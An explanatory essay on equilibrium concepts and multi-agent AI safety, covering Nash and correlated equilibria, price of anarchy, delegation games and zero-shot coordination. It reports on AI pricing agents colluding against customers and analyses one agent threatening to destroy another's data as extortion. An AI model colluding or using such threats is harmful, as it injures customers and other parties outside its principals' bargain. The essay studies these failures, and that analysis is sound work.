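# Equilibrium Concepts and the Alignment of Interacting AI Systems

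## What is an equilibrium, and what does it claim about AI agents that share an environment?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Since the mathematician John Nash gave the concept its modern form in 1950, economists have used it to analyse auctions, labour markets and arms races. Researchers in AI safety now use it too, because AI systems increasingly interact. For example, shopping agents bid against each other, a developer trains two models to argue opposite sides of a question, and one model checks the output of another. Testing a single agent alone doesn't show how other agents affect its results.

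Many safety arguments in this field have the same structure. A researcher defines a game, finds its equilibrium, and shows that agents in that equilibrium tell the truth, accept oversight, or follow the rules of a market. This does not settle whether deployed agents would behave the same way, and to judge that, we need to know exactly what an equilibrium is.

### Two agents and one server

Suppose two companies each run an AI agent that sends queries to the same database server. Each company is its agent's *principal*, the party the agent acts for. An agent can send queries at full rate or hold back. If both hold back, both jobs run well. If one sends at full rate while the other holds back, the first finishes early and the second waits. If both send at full rate, the server crashes and neither gets any results.

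Game theorists call a game with this pattern of payoffs Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The actions are *dare* (here, full rate) and *yield* (hold back). With numbers attached, agent 1's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
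| Agent 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

That table is a complete game in the technical sense. It lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Nothing else about the server or the companies enters the analysis. A player's *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule by which it acts. For an AI agent, the rule is usually a trained network that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A policy may be random, in which case the analysis uses average payoffs. A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the most, given what the other players do. The best response to an agent that yields is to dare, which earns 7 rather than 6, and the best response to an agent that dares is to yield, which earns 2 rather than 0.

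### Nash equilibrium

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described one combination of policies as "countering" another when each player's policy in the first earns it the highest expected payoff available against the others' policies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\pi_i$ for its policy, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. The combination $\pi^*$ is then a Nash equilibrium, in the form that Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, gives the condition, if for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$

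$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*).$$

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a test that is easier to remember. Policies are in equilibrium if, after all the players announced theirs at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider.

Chicken has two equilibria without randomness, (dare, yield) and (yield, dare), and a third in which each agent dares with probability 1/3. If agent 2 dares with probability $p$, agent 1 earns an average of $7(1-p)$ by daring and $2p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 4p$ by yielding. These are equal when $p = 1/3$, so agent 1 has no reason to prefer either action. If agent 1 also dares with probability 1/3, agent 2 is indifferent too. Each agent then earns 14/3 on average, or about 4.67, and the server crashes one time in nine.

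Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. For each combination of policies, he considered the set of combinations in which every player's policy is a best response to the original combination. This set is convex, because a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. And because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, if a sequence of combinations converges and a sequence of best responses to them converges too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the combinations. Shizuo Kakutani had shown that a mapping with these properties must send some point to a set that contains that point. Here, such a point is a combination that is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find an equilibrium,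 or establish how many there are or whether the players will ever reach one.

It matters how many equilibria a game has. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Nash noted that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, lecture notes for an MIT course on multi-agent learning, adds that each player in such a game can plan alone, because any policy that maximises a player's worst-case payoff forms an equilibrium with any such policy of the opponent. In Chicken, by contrast, suppose one developer trains its agent for its part in (dare, yield) while the other trains for (yield, dare). Each agent has learned its part of an equilibrium, but both dare and the server goes down. Outside zero-sum games, then, a developer cannot certify that "this agent plays a Nash equilibrium" by examining that agent alone,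 because the answer also depends on the other agents' policies.

Exact equilibria are also more than a computer can always deliver. Farina gives a three-player game with whole-number payoffs whose only Nash equilibrium requires irrational probabilities, which no finite string of digits can express. Researchers therefore usually work with an *approximate* or *epsilon equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy:

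$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) - \varepsilon.$$

Both inequalities change one player's policy and hold the others fixed, so a Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations only by single players. Suppose two agents can exchange data in an old format, which earns each of them 2, or a new one, which earns each of them 4, while mismatched formats earn both nothing. Using the old format is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone falls from 2 to 0. If both switch together, they double their payoffs, and neither then wants to switch back. The definition of a *coalition-proof equilibrium* excludes such cases by also requiring that no group of players has a joint deviation that benefits its members and that no part of the group would want to break in turn. Joint deviations are realistic for AI agents, because agents that can exchange messages can arrange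 one, and a single update to a model changes every agent that runs on it.

### What a shared signal adds

None of the three Nash equilibria of the server game is attractive. Two favour one agent heavily, and the even-handed one crashes the server. Now add a scheduler that draws an outcome at random from a distribution both agents know and sends each agent only its own part, "dare" or "yield". The scheduler has no power to enforce anything. If each agent does best by obeying, given that the other obeys, the distribution is a *correlated equilibrium*. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the notion in 1974, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, reduces it to a list of linear inequalities. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the signal puts on the joint action $a$. For every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the player may hear, and every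 action $a_i'$ it might take instead,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The sum runs over what the others may have heard, weighted by how likely each case is once the player knows its own recommendation.

Suppose a signal puts probability 1/2 on (yield, yield) and 1/4 on each of the outcomes in which one agent dares. An agent that hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", so it earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by yielding. Each agent hears "yield" with probability 3/4, and both hear it with probability 1/2, so when one agent hears "yield", the other yields with probability 2/3. Obeying then earns $6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$, and daring earns $7 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so the condition holds with equality. Each agent earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac14 \cdot 7 + \tfrac14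 \cdot 2 = 5.25$ on average, and the server never crashes.

No correlated equilibrium gives the two agents a higher total payoff than the signal above. An agent told to yield will do so only if the probability of (yield, yield) is at most twice the probability that it yields and the other dares. Adding the two agents' conditions together shows that (yield, yield) can have a probability of at most one half, which is the probability the signal gives it.

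Aumann's own example for the same payoffs puts probability 1/3 on each of the three outcomes without a crash. It gives each agent 5, for a total of 10, while choosing at random among the Nash equilibria gives them a total of at most 28/3. The signal that gives each agent 5.25 is better on payoff, but Aumann's tolerates more error in the payoff table. An agent that hears "yield" under Aumann's signal expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring, so it would still obey if the payoffs were slightly wrong. If daring against a yielding agent were worth 7.5 instead of 7, agents would still have reason to obey Aumann's signal, but not the one that gives 5.25.

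| Rule for playing the server game | Average payoffs | Chance of a crash | Cost to an agent of daring when its part is to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 dares, agent 2 yields (Nash) | 7, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each dares with probability 1/3 (Nash) | 4.67, 4.67 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Signal with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Signal with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.25, 5.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always yield (no equilibrium) | 6, 6 | 0 | −1 (a gain) |

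A *coarse correlated equilibrium* relaxes the requirement further. Here a player must decide whether to follow the signal before it hears its recommendation, and its only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. The inequality loses its dependence on what the player heard. For every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a} \mu(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

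Rock-paper-scissors has a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the signal is drawn with equal probability from the six outcomes that are not ties. Following the signal scores 0 on average. Committing in advance to any one action also scores 0 on average, because the opponent plays each action a third of the time. The signal is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player that hears "rock" can infer that the opponent has heard "paper" or "scissors", and by switching to scissors it wins half the time and ties the other half. The two notions coincide in games with only two actions per player, such as Chicken, because a commitment to dare changes an agent's behaviour only when it would have heard "yield".

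The three sets are nested. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' recommendations are independent. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because summing the correlated equilibrium inequalities over all the recommendations a player might receive gives the coarse ones. Equilibria in the larger sets are easier to compute. Farina points out that the correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of a game given as a payoff table each form a region bounded by linear constraints, so a linear program can find one quickly, which is not true of Nash equilibria in general. Learning agents also reach the larger sets more readily, but a larger set narrows down their behaviour less.

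### When no signal helps, and what repetition changes

Suppose the same two agents also share a cache of cleaned data, and each can either work to keep it in order (*cooperate*) or leave that work to the other (*defect*).

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would earn more from mutual cooperation. A scheduler cannot change this. If an agent told to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability $x$, it expects to earn $3x$ by obeying and $5x + (1-x) = 1 + 4x$ by defecting, which is larger for every $x$. Aumann makes the same observation about his version of the game. All three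 equilibrium concepts therefore select only mutual defection.

Holt and Roth recount that the prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran it to show that Nash's equilibrium need not predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, later saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story of the two prisoners. In that experiment and many since, people have often managed to cooperate to some degree. Holt and Roth still think the equilibrium is informative, because it explains why cooperation in such games is hard to keep up.

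One way to stabilise cooperation is to play again. Let the agents meet round after round, and let a *discount factor* $\delta$ between 0 and 1 state how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now; one can also read it as the probability that there will be a next round. Consider the policy "cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect for ever". Against this policy, permanent cooperation is worth

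$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

An agent that defects collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

The numerator is what an agent gains in the round when it defects. The denominator is the difference between the best payoff an agent can get in a round and its payoff under punishment. At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At $\delta = 0.3$, defection is worth more, 5.4 compared with 4.3. The threat is also credible, because once both agents have switched to defection, each is best-responding to the other.

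The general result is called the *folk theorem* because it circulated among game theorists long before anyone published it. A player's security level is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can; in the cache game this is 1. If some mixture of outcomes gives every player an average payoff above its security level, then some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces those payoffs, provided that $\delta$ is close enough to 1.

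Cooperation is only one of those equilibria. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in every round, agent 1 cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. Agent 1 averages 4 per round and agent 2 averages 1.5. Agent 2 does badly, but better than under permanent defection, and for $\delta$ of about 0.85 or more neither agent gains by breaking the pattern. We therefore learn very little about how patient agents treat each other from knowing that they have reached an equilibrium of a repeated game.

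The argument also depends on the game never ending. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, a defection there can't be punished, so both defect. Defecting in round 99 then can't jeopardise any later cooperation, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In exact Nash equilibrium, the agents therefore defect in all 100 rounds. Now suppose both agents play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move. The most either can gain by deviating is 2 points, by defecting in the last round, or 0.02 per round. The pair therefore forms an epsilon equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and earns an average of 3 per round, where the exact equilibrium earns 1. Behaviour in an epsilon equilibrium can thus be very different from behaviour in an exact one, even when $\varepsilon$, which limits what a player can gain by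 changing its policy, is small.

### Changing states and first moves

Repeated games assume that agents play the same game in every round, but real agents change their surroundings. For example, queries sent now lengthen the queue that both agents face a minute later. A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, adds a state $s$ to the model. In each step the agents choose a joint action $a$, agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. An agent's payoff is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. The Nash condition is the same, but it now applies to policies that map states to actions. A repeated game is a Markov game with one state. Markov games are the standard model for agents that learn by trial and error alongside other agents. Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement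 Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, describe such agents as players in a stochastic game who start without knowing its rewards or how its states change.

The order of moves can matter as much as the payoffs. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the other, the follower, observes the commitment and best-responds. The leader chooses the policy $\pi_L$ that maximises $u_L(\pi_L, \mathrm{BR}(\pi_L))$, where $\mathrm{BR}$ is the follower's best response (if there are several, the usual convention is that the follower picks the one the leader prefers). In the server game, a company that visibly hard-codes its agent to run at full rate gets 7, and the other company's agent gets 2. The model fits a developer who fixes a monitoring rule before the monitored agent acts, but it doesn't fit a case where both companies think they have moved first.

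### Equilibrium as a prediction

To call a combination of policies an equilibrium is to state a fact about a payoff table. Predicting that deployed agents will follow those policies requires three more assumptions. First, the payoffs in the table must be the ones the agents pursue, which may differ from the reward a developer wrote down and from the principal's profit. Second, each agent must optimise those payoffs, at least approximately. Third, each must correctly predict what the others will do.

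Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, show that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is immediate, since a rational player that knows the others' choices best-responds to them. The result doesn't require any player to know that the others are rational.

The strongest assumption in that argument is that each agent knows what the others will choose. Two agents can be perfectly rational, know the rules and payoffs of the server game, and know that the other knows them, yet still crash the server because each expects the other to yield. Aumann had already complained in 1987 that the usual defence of Nash equilibrium is circular, since each player does their part because they believe the other will, and he called this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but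 hardly compelling".

When players are unsure of each other, Aumann and Brandenburger look at the players' beliefs instead of their actions. With two players, the beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the game, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs. With three or more, they must also share a common prior, meaning that their probability estimates differ only because their information differs. Their beliefs must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The paper gives examples in which the conclusion fails when any one of these conditions is missing. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Agents may still reach an equilibrium without them, but the result then gives no reason to expect one.

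Aumann's own remedy was to require less. He proved that if players share a common prior, and each maximises its expected payoff given its information in every state of the world, then their actions, as seen by an outside observer, are distributed as a correlated equilibrium. This requires no scheduler, and the players don't need to know what the others are doing. Chalkiadakis and colleagues object that agents in most real environments do not start from common information. They also think it highly improbable that all the agents held the same beliefs at some earlier stage, as the assumption implies. They report the defence that a common prior is a reasonable assumption for people who have always received the same information. The objection is therefore strongest for agents from different developers. Copies of one model that read the same data come closer to a common prior than most groups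 of people do, though their similar beliefs can still be wrong.

Players may also acquire correct expectations without reasoning their way to them. Holt and Roth describe an equilibrium as a possible resting point of a process in which players keep adjusting to one another. This assumes no rationality beyond a search for better results. They report that in laboratory experiments with people, behaviour in some games converges quickly to equilibrium, often after a first few rounds that look nothing like it, while in other games equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long people play. For trained agents, the corresponding question is whether their learning process converges, and to what. Chalkiadakis and colleagues doubt that it is even sensible to require agents that learn in real environments to converge to an equilibrium.

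### Equilibrium as a design target

Market designers use the same mathematics in reverse, starting from the behaviour they want and looking for rules that make it an equilibrium. Holt and Roth's main example is the clearinghouse that assigns graduates of American medical schools to hospitals. In the 1940s, hospitals competed by hiring students earlier and earlier, eventually more than a year before graduation. Applicants now rank the posts they want, and an algorithm designed by Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson does the matching. Under its rules, an applicant does best by reporting true preferences, whatever the other applicants do, so an adviser can honestly recommend this to everyone. If the advice given to a group were not an equilibrium, at least one person would do better by ignoring it when the others followed theirs.

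If agents depart from an equilibrium offered as a prediction, the prediction was wrong. If a designer was aiming for that equilibrium, the designer can change the rules and try again, and the analysis helps to locate the fault. Good design can also remove the most troublesome premise, that agents have correct expectations about one another. Because truthful reporting is best for an applicant no matter what others report, the applicant doesn't need to predict their reports. The first two premises remain. Participants must want what the designer supposes they want, and they must see that truthfulness serves those wants, learn it, or trust someone who tells them so.

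A developer who trains AI agents can shape the players as well as the rules, which the designers of the medical match could not do. By choosing the reward and running the training, the developer can make honest or cautious behaviour the equilibrium of the training game. Once deployed, the agents play a game in which their payoffs depend on what they have come to pursue, and the other players are whichever agents share the environment.

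## Is an equilibrium good for the people whose agents are in it?

Even when training works perfectly, so that each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and best-responds to the others, the principals can all end up worse off than if their agents had acted differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example. For some larger games, mathematicians can calculate exactly how large this loss can be.

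### The price of anarchy

Suppose thousands of agents route deliveries across a city, each for a different principal who only wants a short journey. One route always takes 1 hour. The other takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses it, so it takes 1 hour when every agent uses it and less otherwise. In equilibrium every agent therefore takes the second route, and every delivery takes 1 hour.

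A planner could do better. With a fraction $x$ of the traffic on the second route, the average journey in hours is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 0.75. Half the deliveries still take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes. If the agents took turns, every principal would average 45 minutes and would prefer that to the equilibrium. But an agent whose turn it is to go the slow way can cut its journey from 60 minutes to about 30 by switching, so the arrangement isn't stable.

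The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any outcome could achieve. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size, as long as the travel time on each road is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of its traffic. The limit is higher if travel time can rise more steeply with traffic. If the second route takes $x^{10}$ hours, the equilibrium still takes everyone an hour, while the best average is about 0.28 hours, a ratio of 3.5. The ratio grows without bound as the power increases.

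Extra options can also hurt everyone. In a network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, there are two routes across town. Each combines a road that always takes 1 hour with a road that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of traffic using it, but in opposite orders. Traffic splits evenly and every journey takes 1.5 hours. Then the city opens an instant link between the midpoints of the two routes, so that an agent can take both of the roads that depend on traffic. Neither ever takes longer than the 1-hour road it replaces, so every agent does this, and every journey takes 2 hours. A new tool or interface for AI agents could have the same effect, leaving every principal worse off even though each agent is right to use it.

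Limits like 4/3 hold only if the constants in the travel-time formulas cannot be negative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that without this condition there is no limit, even if every travel time that can occur is positive and rises with traffic. Two agents with two options each are enough to show this. Suppose links A and B each take $x - 0.99$ hours when $x$ agents use them, which is 0.01 hours for one agent and 1.01 for two. Agent 1 can take A, or make a detour over B and then a private road that takes 0.99 hours. Agent 2 can take B, or make a detour over A and then a similar private road. If both go direct, each needs 0.01 hours. If both make the detour, each needs 1 hour, and an agent that switches alone joins the other on a link and needs 1.01. Both detours together are therefore an equilibrium, in which each agent takes a hundred times as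 long as in the best outcome. Fitting a line to measured delays can easily produce formulas like $x - 0.99$, so a developer who relies on one of these theorems has to check the signs of the fitted numbers first.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The agents in the routing game have different goals and are worse off as a result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures between agents by the agents' incentives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

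| Failure | What the agents pursue | What people want from them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same objective | Cooperation | Two cars make way for an ambulance on opposite sides |
| Conflict | Different objectives that partly overlap | Cooperation | Each agent overuses a shared fishery |
| Collusion | Objectives that leave room for a joint gain | Competition | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

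Miscoordination requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, as they do when they win or lose as a team. Agents that each want the same prize for themselves prefer different outcomes. Conflict is any outcome of a game with mixed motives in which some player could do better without another doing worse, so the term covers the routing equilibrium as well as fighting. In a low-stakes example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could find a table.

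Collusion is different because the principals may welcome it. When pricing agents avoid undercutting each other, the sellers gain and their customers pay higher prices. An equilibrium can therefore benefit everyone whose agent is in it while harming people who have no agent there. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that audits of single agents will miss this harm, since each agent faithfully pursues its assigned goal and the harm arises only from their interaction. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens.

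Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, because agents that communicate and reason well about each other should find a common plan. They warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, since more capable agents are also better at pursuing the incentives that cause them.

### Separating control from cooperation

A principal whose agent does badly needs to know whether the agent served them poorly or the agents worked together poorly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models these two problems separately. A *delegation game* consists of two games with the same actions, one with payoffs for the agents and the other with payoffs for their principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

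In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car gets 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. If both take the same road, each loses 3 on A or 2 on B.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does best by taking A whatever the other does, so both take A and get 3. If the cars tossed a coin for the autobahn, each could get 4 on average. When the passengers' payoffs match the cars', this is purely a failure of cooperation. If passenger 1 preferred the beach, there would also be a failure of control.

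Sourbut and colleagues split each kind of failure into alignment and capability, which gives four measures between 0 and 1:

- *Individual alignment* (IA) compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after rescaling both so that only the preferences count. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* (IC) is how much of the range between its worst and best possible payoff an agent secures, given what the others do. An agent with IC = 1 plays a best response.
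- *Collective alignment* (CA) is how close the agents' preferences are to one another's.
- *Collective capability* (CC) is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the highest total payoff available.

Perfect scores on the two individual measures guarantee almost nothing about how well the principals do. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0.01, and a lone defector gets 1.01 while the other player gets 0. If each agent matches its principal perfectly and best-responds perfectly, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Each principal then gets 0.99 less than under mutual cooperation, which is 98% of the range of payoffs in the game. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this figure can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

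Their main welfare result puts a ceiling on the loss. Let $\hat w_\star$ be the highest average payoff the principals could get and $\hat w(\sigma)$ the average they do get when the agents play $\sigma$. Then

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w(\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\,\hat m^{\top}(\mathbf 1 - IA) \;+\; r^*\bigl[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-CC)(w_\star - w_0)\bigr] \;+\; R(\sigma).$$

The first term grows as agents diverge from their principals, weighted by how strong each principal's preferences are ($\hat m$). Here $n$ is the number of agents and $K$ is a constant. In the square brackets, $w_0$ is the agents' average payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium, $w_\epsilon$ is the worst they can get when they respond only as well as their individual capability allows, and $w_\star$ is the best they could get. The brackets thus add up the losses from individual mistakes and from failing to cooperate. The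 factor $r^*$ converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.

The remainder $R$ accounts for agents weighing the parties differently from how the principals would. If one developer writes its agent's rewards on a scale ten times larger, two agents that maximise their combined reward will favour that developer's principal, even though each agent's preferences match its own principal's exactly. With perfect scores for individual alignment and both capabilities, no principal could do better without another doing worse, but achieving the highest total also requires the agents' scales to match the principals'.

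Sourbut and colleagues checked the bound on random games with about ten outcomes, changing one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy coordination is in such small games. They also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate, but capability was much harder because an observer seldom sees what else the agents could have achieved. Estimating capability requires observing the agents both alone and together, so a developer can't get all four measures from testing one agent.

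The theorem uses collective capability to measure how much welfare the agents obtained, whether through promises, messages or norms, but it does not explain how to raise that welfare.

### Agreeing on the goal is not enough

The two detouring agents were stuck in a bad equilibrium, although their game also has a good one in which both take the direct route. Agents can also clash even when their principals agree on what a good outcome is and train them for exactly that.

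Suppose two companies share a machine that only one agent can use at a time. Using it alone is worth 4 per round and waiting is worth 0. If both agents try to use it, the job fails and each company loses 1. Before deployment, the companies agree on a *welfare function*, a rule for ranking outcomes for the two of them together. They want the highest total, divided equally. Taking turns achieves this and earns each company an average of 2 per round.

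Each company then trains its own agent. The agents can take turns in two ways, with agent 1 taking either the odd rounds or the even ones. Both are equilibria, because an agent that tries out of turn loses 1. If each company trains its agent to take the odd rounds, the agents clash as in the server game. Both jobs fail in every odd round, the machine is idle in every even one, and each company averages −0.5, although both trained for the outcome they had agreed on. This is the *equilibrium selection problem*. Agents that also punish breaches, as equilibria of repeated games often require, would do even worse, because each would treat the other's attempts as a breach.

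The companies could solve this problem with one phone call. It becomes harder when the machine is worth 6 per round to company 1 and only 2 to company 2. Giving company 1 every round produces the highest total. Giving it one round in four equalises the payoffs, at an average of 1.5 per round each. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each company half the rounds, for averages of 3 and 1. All three divisions are equilibria. Hammond and colleagues list bargaining solutions among the remedies for conflict, and note that it is contentious whether there is always a right equilibrium to find. A bargaining solution selects a division, but the companies must first agree on which solution to use.

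Agents may also lack a common prior, so that the same information leads them to different probabilities. For example, an agent might threaten to destroy another's data unless it receives some resources. The target loses 20 if it hands them over and 100 if its data is destroyed. It can't tell whether the threatener is bluffing or has bound itself to carry out the threat. It does best to give in if it thinks the probability of a binding threat is above 0.2 (20/100).

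If both agents put that chance at 0.5, a threatener that can bind itself does so, and the target pays. If both put it at 0.1, the threatener foresees a refusal and doesn't bind itself. Nobody destroys the data in either case. But if the threatener uses 0.5 and assumes that the target does too, while the target uses 0.1, the threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out a threat that leaves both worse off. This is the *prior selection problem*. The standard equilibrium concept for games with private information assumes a common prior, so the problem doesn't appear there. A common prior prevents this outcome, though it still allows extortion, as the 0.5 case shows.

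The companies could remove both problems by agreeing on every detail of their agents' learning algorithms, or by deploying one joint agent. A smaller step is to agree on procedures for the highest-stakes encounters, such as a bargaining rule and a way of computing probabilities from data both sides can see. Averaging the beliefs the agents report wouldn't work, because the target gains by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

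One objection is that both problems arise because the agents don't know their partners, and companies able to agree on so much could simply tell each agent how the other works. I think it's fair to reply that agents will encounter far more things than companies can settle in advance, and that an agent can know a good deal about its partner and still guess wrong about the point that matters.

### Coordinating with a stranger

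*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies designers who can agree beforehand on a training method but not on the policies it produces. Their agents then meet once, with no chance to adapt. In the paper's simplest game, two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

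Matching on any lever is a Nash equilibrium. An agent trained by self-play, against copies of itself, settles on one of the 1.0 levers, and nothing in the game determines which. When it meets an agent from another training run, the two match about one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever, although it is the only one that both agents can single out from the payoffs alone.

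Other-Play changes what training rewards. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, which here means every way of shuffling the nine equal levers, and let $J$ be the payoff the two agents share. Training then looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr).$$

In each round of training, the agent plays with a partner whose version of the policy has randomly shuffled labels. Always pulling lever 3 now earns 1/9 on average, because the partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues prove that if the game has no meaningful labels, a designer whose counterpart uses Other-Play can't gain by using anything else.

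They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints under strict limits. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
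| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column does not predict the differences in the second. The extra task, designed specifically for Hanabi, helped more than Other-Play alone, and combining the two helped most. In a preliminary test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and even with a complete list, two agents that use it may fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two agents choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice. After a successful first round, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Each rule is optimal under Other-Play, but if one agent repeats and the other switches, they will choose different levers.

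Language models, however, read the labels that Other-Play ignores. Shared labels can help them coordinate, but training can also attach those labels to clashing conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers created the clash on purpose, so the result shows how harmful such a clash is but not how common.

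In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) looked for clashes that nobody had built in. In their game Cat & Dog, one agent sees an animal and can either signal to the other with a light, at no penalty, or remove a wall, at a penalty of 5, so that the other sees the animal too. The pair earns 10 if the second agent guesses correctly and loses 10 if it guesses wrong. The agents can also stop early for a small reward. They would earn 10 with a shared code for the light, but they haven't agreed on one, so their best plan is to remove the wall and earn a certain 5.

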